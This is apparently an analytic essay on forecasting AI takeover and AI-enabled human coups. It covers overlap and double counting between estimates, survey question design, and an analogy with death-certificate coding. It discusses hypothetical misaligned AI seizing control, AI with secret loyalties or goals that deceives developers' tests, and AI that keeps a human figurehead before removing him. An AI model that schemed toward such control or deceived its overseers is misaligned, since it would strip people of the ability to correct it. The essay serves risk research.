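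Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose that people attempt coups equally often in all 100 futures, and that AI systems always give the leader lasting control in the 70 safe futures but do so only one time in ten in the other 30. For every 70 successful coups in safe futures, there are three in the others (30 × 0.1), so only 3 in 73 successful coups, or about 4%, prevent an AI takeover. This is below the 10% at which the commenter's argument breaks even.

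Another participant disagreed with Finnveden's view that AI takeover would be much less likely after a coup, because the international race might continue and misaligned AI might go on using the new ruler for a while. A successful coup would also be evidence of general carelessness. Almost nobody wants a coup, and some of the precautions against one, such as good security and alignment audits, also protect against AI takeover. If a country as powerful as the United States had failed to take them, it would probably have neglected alignment too.

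Such carelessness would make coup attempts more common in futures heading for AI takeover. If attempts were five times as common there, about 18% of successful coups (15 in 85) would prevent an AI takeover. They would have to be ten times as common to restore the commenter's even split.

Fear of misalignment could, however, make a human takeover less likely. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that a company able to build secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI has secret goals of its own. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, and even a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover might deter him. 80,000 Hours also expects that doubts about alignment could discourage power grabs.

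Davidson wasn't convinced, because he thought secret loyalties would probably become feasible before AI could deceive its developers unaided. A large research effort could train a system to pass specific tests, while a scheming AI would have to work out how to pass them by itself. A company might also have good evidence that its AI was aligned, or might already be deploying it widely despite some risk. But Davidson accepted that a coup leader would need to spread the AI faster than otherwise, and that a company worried about misalignment might hesitate to do that.

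A simpler reason the two kinds of takeover may occur in the same futures is that both need very capable AI. Suppose that 40 of the 70 safe futures are safe only because nobody builds such AI. The ten human takeovers must then come from the other 60 futures, half of which are heading for AI takeover. If the human takeovers are spread evenly across those 60, they prevent five AI takeovers, and the total number of takeovers is 35.

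Finnveden's argument seems the strongest of these about lasting human rule, because a coup leader must give his AI systems the means to betray him. It suggests adding the two probabilities overstates the total only slightly, at least among futures where very capable AI exists. But the argument applies only if the leader actually ends up in control.

### The figurehead takeover

Finnveden raised the possibility of a figurehead takeover. In his scenario, AI systems are practically certain to end up in control, but for a time they keep a human leader, who believes he is in charge, because he is useful in international politics.

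Finnveden's argument holds if a coup in which the AI did not stay obedient counts as an AI takeover. Human takeovers then include only the coups in which AI stayed obedient, and an AI takeover is unlikely to follow those. But if coups with disobedient AI are counted as human takeovers, the conclusion reverses, because an AI takeover becomes quite likely after a human one.

Suppose that AI takes over in 30 of 100 possible futures, and that a coup leader declares himself ruler of the world in ten of the 100. In six of those ten, his AI systems obey him permanently. In the other four, he is a figurehead whom they later remove, so those four are among the 30 AI takeovers.

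| How a forecaster counts the four figureheads | Human takeovers | AI takeovers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As AI takeovers | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| As human takeovers | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| As both | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Some kind of takeover happens in 36 futures, but a forecaster who counts the four figurehead cases as both human and AI takeovers and then adds the two totals will get 40, because those four are counted twice. Classification also affects how the two risks seem to be related. If the figurehead cases count only as AI takeovers, none of the six human takeovers leads to an AI takeover, so human takeover seems to protect against AI takeover. If they count as human takeovers followed by AI takeovers, AI ends up in control after four of the ten human takeovers. That 40% is higher than the 30% across all futures, so AI takeover seems more likely after a human takeover.

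Two forecasters could therefore agree about what happens in all 100 futures and still disagree about whether human takeover makes AI takeover more or less likely. As Finnveden pointed out, the label doesn't change the practical result. In this example, the coups don't prevent any AI takeovers, because AI ends up in control in the same 30 futures with or without them.

It would be hard to tell a real dictator from a figurehead for an AI. The AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive who seizes power with loyal AI and one whose AI is exploiting him "look basically identical from the outside". The chief executive couldn't tell either if he had no reliable way to inspect the AI's goals. Organizers of a forecasting tournament would struggle to score a question about whether the human or the AI was in control while the ruler was still in place. Researchers can still ask it in a survey, because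 respondents only have to say what they think would be true.

### Questions that would separate the two

A survey could get round most of these problems by asking who will hold control at a stated date. It would have to name a territory, because control of the United States and control of the world are different events, and define control by what someone could do. For example, respondents could divide 100% among four answers for the world on 1 January 2100:

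- no single group of people or AI systems has lasting control;
- one person or a small group has lasting control, and could replace the AI systems they rely on;
- AI systems have lasting control, and no human could overrule or replace them;
- none of these, for instance because humanity is extinct from another cause.

The answers don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. An ordered coup, a secret-loyalty coup or a gradual concentration of power belongs under the second answer if it leads to lasting rule over the world. A figurehead takeover belongs under the third, even if the figurehead still appears to rule in 2100, because he couldn't replace the AI systems.

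A survey could add a follow-up question on how likely it is that a person or small group will have used AI to seize the world before that date, whoever controls it in 2100. Respondents would split this probability among the same four answers. In the example with the figureheads, they would put 6% under human control and 4% under AI control. The survey would then show how likely respondents think people are to seize power with AI, and how likely those people are to lose it to the AI afterwards.

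The date the survey asks about could change the answers. Some respondents might expect a dictator who could still replace his AI systems in 2040 but could no longer do so by 2060. They would count him as a human ruler if asked about 2040 and as the victim of an AI takeover if asked about 2060. Asking about both dates would show how many human takeovers respondents expect to last.

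## Can figures from different sources be added or compared?

Readers can add or compare figures from different sources only if they know which events each figure covers. The table shows how the main sources treat the four test cases. Each takeover is assumed to start in the United States, lead to permanent rule over the world within the source's time limit, and kill few people. A head of state leads the ordered coup, and a chief executive leads the secret-loyalty coup. "Counted" means that the event is included once in a figure whose description covers it, even if that figure also covers other events.

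| Source | Ordered coup | Secret-loyalty coup | Figurehead takeover | Gradual concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues; 2026 summit survey | Unclear | Unclear | Absorbed | Unclear |
| Clarke and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tournament questions on mass death or collapse | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Counted twice | Counted twice | Counted twice | Counted |
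| Carlsmith, over 10% | Dropped | Unclear | Absorbed | Dropped |
| Ord, all rows | Counted | Counted | Absorbed | Counted |
| Christiano, 46% | Counted | Counted | Absorbed | Counted |
| Shlegeris, 35% | Dropped | Dropped | Absorbed | Dropped |
| Davidson, 10% | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Dropped |
| AI Futures Project, 2% to 20% | Dropped | Counted | Dropped | Unclear |

Four of the ten rows count the ordered coup once, and four leave it out. Questions about mass death or collapse leave out every test case, because few people die in them. Estimates of takeover by misaligned AI leave out the coups in which AI obeys, but include the figurehead takeover, because AI ends up in control. Ord's and Christiano's categories for a ruined future could include almost all of the cases, but neither lists human takeover separately. The expert ratings count a coup twice because they list causes and outcomes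 separately.

Even the two estimates of human takeover itself are incomplete. Davidson's covers coups but not lawful concentration of power, and the AI Futures Project's covers takeovers by chief executives but not by presidents.

Adding two figures can count the same outcome twice, depending on which figures they are. Christiano's 46% already includes the ordered coup, so adding Davidson's 10% to it would count that coup twice. Adding Davidson's 10% to Shlegeris's 35% avoids this problem because the 35% leaves out the ordered coup.

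### How far apart the possible totals are

If two categories overlap by an unknown amount, their combined probability still has limits. For any events A and B,

larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B),

and the total can't exceed 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives human takeover a 10% chance and AI takeover a 15% chance. If every human takeover later turns into an AI takeover, the chance of at least one is 15%. If the two never happen in the same future, it is 25%.

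An estimate of the overlap narrows this range. If she thinks AI ends up in control after 20% to 40% of human takeovers, both happen in 2% to 4% of futures, and the total is between 21% and 23%. If the two takeovers were independent, the overlap would be 1.5% and the total 23.5%, but people who have thought about how they are related disagree about whether one makes the other more or less likely.

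The limits apply only if both figures cover the same place and period. Putting Davidson's 10% and Shlegeris's 35% into the formula gives a range of 35% to 45%, but Davidson was thinking of the United States over 30 years and Shlegeris of AI takeover within ten. Over 30 years, the lower limit still holds, because a longer period can't reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The true chance could exceed the upper limit, because AI could take over after the first ten years and people could seize power in other countries. The range combines the beliefs of two people, who might both reject it.

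The limits hold for one person's probabilities, and for averages if the same people answered every question, but they can fail for medians.

Correlations between the scenarios in the survey by Clarke and colleagues don't show how much the scenarios overlap. When a reader asked whether the scenarios were correlated, Clarke posted the coefficients and found only weak correlations between some of them. These coefficients show whether people who gave war a high probability also gave misuse a high one, but not how often respondents expected both in the same future. Another reader thought that the misaligned-AI scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse, but the survey hadn't asked about this. Clarke and colleagues listed doubt about whether the scenarios were separate among the survey's main limitations.

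### One set of beliefs, several headlines

A probability of AI takeover can be turned into a probability of extinction with one more estimate. Shlegeris gives AI takeover a 35% chance within ten years, and Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gives extinction a 25% chance if AI takes over. Together these imply

0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%,

or about 9%, for extinction that follows an AI takeover. A newspaper could report the same beliefs as a 35% risk or a 9% risk. It could also report an 18% risk of death for the average person, because Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die after a takeover.

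The 9% combines estimates from Shlegeris and Greenblatt. It is the chance that AI takes over within ten years and that humanity then dies out within 300 years, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction within ten years. It also leaves out extinction without a takeover. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover, but he didn't publish the 9% himself.

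Greenblatt's definition of death complicates the conversion further. He counts people as dead if AI systems change them without their informed consent in ways that effectively turn them into different people. If AI systems changed everyone this way, humanity could count as extinct under his definition, but a tournament judge who counted the living population would say it was not.

The headline figure of 9% depends heavily on the chance of extinction after a takeover. It would be 3.5% if that chance were 10%, and 31.5% if it were 90%. Greenblatt writes that changing the chance from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't affect what people do.

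One forecaster published enough detail in 2023 to show the same effect with a single person's beliefs. He divided the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven outcomes that add up to 100%. They included a 9% chance that a rogue AI controls the world, a 1% chance that a rogue AI has killed everyone, and a 2% chance of extinction from something else. He also gave a 4% chance to a worldwide dictatorship that a person had started by intentionally misusing AI, which makes this one of the few forecasts with a separate figure for human takeover. Any of these could be reported as his view of the risk:

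| What the headline is about | Probability |
|---|---|
| A rogue AI has killed everyone by 2100 | 1% |
| Humanity is extinct by 2100 from any cause | 3% |
| A rogue AI controls the world or has killed everyone by 2100 | 10% |
| The same, or an AI-enabled dictatorship rules the world | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI within a century, if a minimally dangerous AI exists by 2070 | 28% |

The last figure is higher partly because it assumes that dangerous AI arrives and partly because it covers a longer period. The same two changes affected answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who completed a follow-up survey had given AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, they gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200. The follow-up question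 didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction, but the assumption and the later date probably explain most of the thirteenfold difference between 0.225% and 3%.

People with the same beliefs can also give different figures if they interpret "permanent" differently. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions based on the value the future actually loses with definitions based on the expected loss. Suppose that in 10 of 100 equally likely futures a dictator takes over the world with AI, and that his regime seems likely to last in all ten but actually lasts in only four. The first kind of definition gives a 4% chance of existential catastrophe. The second could give 10%, because each takeover greatly reduces the expected value of the future when it happens. Greaves points out that somebody living shortly after the takeover couldn't be certain whether the regime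 would last.

### Ord's estimates beside the tournament's

Hadshar lists the superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction beside Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe. She notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and that his estimates run to 2120, while the tournament forecasts end at 2100, so the two are not directly comparable. The last column below shows how many times higher Ord's figure is.

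| Danger | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| All dangers | 1% | 16.7% | 17 |

A reader can estimate how much of a gap comes from definitions by finding a broader question that the same forecasters answered. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. A man-made epidemic that permanently ruined humanity's future would almost certainly kill that many people, so their probability for Ord's event should be no higher than about 0.8%, or about 1% over 100 years if the yearly risk stays constant.

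Ord's 3.3% is still more than three times as high. Definitions and dates could explain most of the 330-fold gap, but the rest must come from different beliefs about epidemics. The organisers asked about pathogens only in the survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants therefore hadn't discussed those forecasts in their teams.

This method works less well for AI, because an AI takeover can ruin humanity's future without killing many people. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity. They could agree with Ord's 10% if they also gave an almost 8% chance of AI catastrophes with fewer deaths, but the tournament had no question about those.

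Evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute's later project makes that unlikely. Its sceptics, mostly superforecasters, expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future about four centuries later than the worried participants did. Such displacement doesn't require any deaths, so a definition based on deaths can't explain this disagreement. The worried group's median estimate was also more than 30 times the sceptics' on both of the project's questions about disaster, one about extinction or collapse and the other about mass death.

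In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Different definitions can't explain this gap either, because both groups answered the same questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the 3% as the estimate of the tournament's "forecasters", without mentioning that it came from 29 experts and that 88 superforecasters gave a much lower figure.

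Hadshar's table also includes Carlsmith twice, which shows how hard it is to match different definitions. His 5% for permanent disempowerment appears beside the forecasts of extinction. Beside the forecasts of mass death is a figure of about 14%, which comes from multiplying his first four premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires about $1 trillion of damage, not 800 million deaths. A financial crash that AI systems deliberately caused could meet it without killing anyone. Carlsmith could therefore give his 14% and still agree with the superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death.

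The AI Impacts surveys are also easy to misuse in such comparisons. On its wiki, AI Impacts describes one of its own results as a 5–10% "extinction risk" without mentioning disempowerment. Someone who compared this with the tournament's 0.38% would think both figures were for extinction.

### Is the gap with Samotsvety a real disagreement?

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened before the relevant kind of AI existed. The group published this in September, while the tournament was still running. Its estimate is almost twelve times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death caused by AI.

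A reader of the tournament's results asked how much weight to give Samotsvety when its forecast differed so much from the superforecasters'. Someone replied that the two forecasts seemed hard to compare directly, but that the gap was large enough to suggest a substantial disagreement. The same person listed the tournament's larger sample and its rewards for accuracy as reasons to favour the superforecasters, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and had more technical expertise.

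Some arithmetic supports that judgement. Someone who accepted both figures would have to believe that at most 8.5% of AI takeovers kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years (2.13 ÷ 25). Greenblatt expects takeovers to kill about half of humanity on average. For the average to be that high, at least 44% of takeovers must kill more than a tenth, even if those kill everyone and all the others kill exactly a tenth:

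0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 10% ≈ 50%.

With Samotsvety's 25%, this would give at least an 11% chance of a takeover that kills more than a tenth of humanity. That is about five times the superforecasters' figure, down from twelve times. The calculation is rough, because Greenblatt doesn't say that the deaths would happen within five years, and Samotsvety's forecasters may expect fewer deaths.

Comparing forecasters' past accuracy can't replace checking whether they forecast the same event. In the discussion of *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a reader asked whether the group or the forecasting platform Metaculus was better or more biased. Someone replied that Samotsvety's combined forecasts would comfortably outperform those of the Metaculus community. That would be a good reason to prefer Samotsvety's number if both had forecast the same event, but a good record doesn't make a forecast of takeover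 comparable with a forecast of mass death.

The largest gap between estimates may come mostly from different definitions of catastrophe. Experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, about 60 times the 0.35% chance that the tournament's AI experts gave AI. The survey counted one million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparison with tournaments difficult.

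Saeri and colleagues report that their experts' judgements were within a factor of ten of forecasts on prediction platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses. The closer match suggests that the severity threshold explains much of the 60-fold gap, though some of the rest may be due to who answered. The survey's participants specialise in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

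### A grid for who ends up in control

Another reader of the tournament's results wanted future tournaments to include questions on authoritarian takeover, dystopia and permanent loss of control to AI. These questions would cover much of what the existing ones leave out, but a brutal world dictatorship would count as both an authoritarian takeover and a dystopia, so anyone who added the answers would count it twice.

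A grid can prevent this by classifying each future by both who controls the world on a certain date and whether the AI systems acted as instructed. Respondents would divide 100% among its six cells. Chin recommends describing risks by several such features instead of by a single label.

| Who controls the world in 2100? | AI acted as instructed | AI acted against instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | Ordered coup, secret-loyalty coup, gradual concentration | AI disobeys, but a small group regains control and keeps it |
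| AI systems | People deliberately hand over power | Figurehead takeover, other AI takeovers |
| Neither | No takeover | AI attempts a takeover and fails |

The grid separates an AI takeover from a voluntary transfer of power, which some people would welcome. It also shows how much of the risk of human takeover comes from AI that works as intended. But the figurehead takeover falls in the same cell as AI takeovers that didn't begin with a coup, so the survey would need another question to distinguish them.

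It would also need a written rule about whose instructions matter. A secret-loyalty coup belongs in the first column if the rule refers to "the people who directed the AI, openly or in secret", and in the second if it refers to the AI's official users.

Other mixed cases need rules too. Suppose a dictator dies in 2090 and his AI systems go on ruling by the instructions he left. No living person controls the world, but the systems are still doing what a person wanted. The survey could count this as human control while the systems follow his instructions, or as AI control from the day he dies. Either rule would work as long as every respondent sees it before answering.

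Researchers who want to keep their existing categories can ask about the overlap directly: "If a person or small group uses AI to seize the world, how likely is it that AI systems end up in control?" If a respondent gives human takeover a 10% chance and answers 30% to this question, the overlap is 3%. This is practical for two categories, but 24 risks form 276 pairs. For a list that long, it would be easier to ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens.

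### How death certificates avoid double counting

Health statisticians have a similar problem. Suppose a man with diabetes breaks his hip in a fall, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. If the statistics counted him under diabetes, falls and pneumonia, adding the three totals would count his death three times.

The rules in the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases deal with this by giving every death one *underlying cause*. The doctor records the chain of events that led to the death, starting with the immediate cause and working back. Other conditions that contributed go in a separate part of the certificate. The underlying cause is the disease or injury that started the chain, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the injury. In this example, the underlying cause is the fall.

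Totals for underlying causes can be added, because each death appears in only one of them. Statisticians can also count every certificate that mentions pneumonia, which shows how often it contributes to a death. That count overlaps with the counts for other conditions, so they can't be added together.

Forecasters could keep the same two sets of figures. In a figurehead takeover, the coup comes first and gives the misaligned AI its opportunity. Under the rules for death certificates, the coup would be the underlying cause and the misalignment a contributing one. The grid classifies futures by who controls the world in the end, so it would count the same event as an AI takeover. Each method counts the event once, but a total that took human takeovers from the first and AI takeovers from the second would count it twice.

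The choice between them depends on what the figures are for. The World Health Organization's rules classify a death by the first cause in the chain, because preventing that cause prevents everything that follows. The same approach would also suit a funder deciding how much to spend on preventing coups. Someone who wants to know how likely humanity is to lose control to AI would do better to classify futures by how they end.

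Health statisticians have also had to deal with changes in definition. When the United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, its National Center for Health Statistics coded a set of deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new rules. The new rules attributed about 30% fewer of the same deaths to influenza and pneumonia. Without this check, the change in rules would have looked like a real drop in deaths from these diseases. AI researchers could similarly ask one group of forecasters about extinction, mass death and loss of control to see how much their answers change with the definition.

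The comparison with cause-of-death coding is limited because coders classify deaths that have already happened, while forecasters have to imagine the whole chain of events. Even for past deaths, doctors sometimes fill in certificates wrongly. Two forecasters may also imagine different chains for the same takeover, and a rule for choosing the underlying cause can't remove that disagreement.

### The costs of asking more

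More precise questions make surveys longer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a full set of answers contained 38 entries for each risk. Ten described how severe the harm might be in the two scenarios, and the other 28 rated the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups and the vulnerability of different industries. Saeri and colleagues decided against dividing the risks more finely because it would have been too much work for the experts over three rounds. A survey about takeovers could include more detail if it dropped most of the other questions.

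Adding options to a question can also change the answers, because people tend to give some probability to every option listed. Five of the grid's six cells describe AI or a small group in control, or an attempt by AI to gain control, so the layout could make takeovers seem more likely. A vivid description of a coup could have the same effect.

Researchers could test for this by giving half the respondents the full grid and the other half a shorter version, but they would need a large sample. The 80 experts' answers on power centralization probably had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With 40 people in each half and the same spread of answers, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. A wording effect of 10 points could then easily be mistaken for chance, even though it would be as large as Davidson's estimate for a coup.
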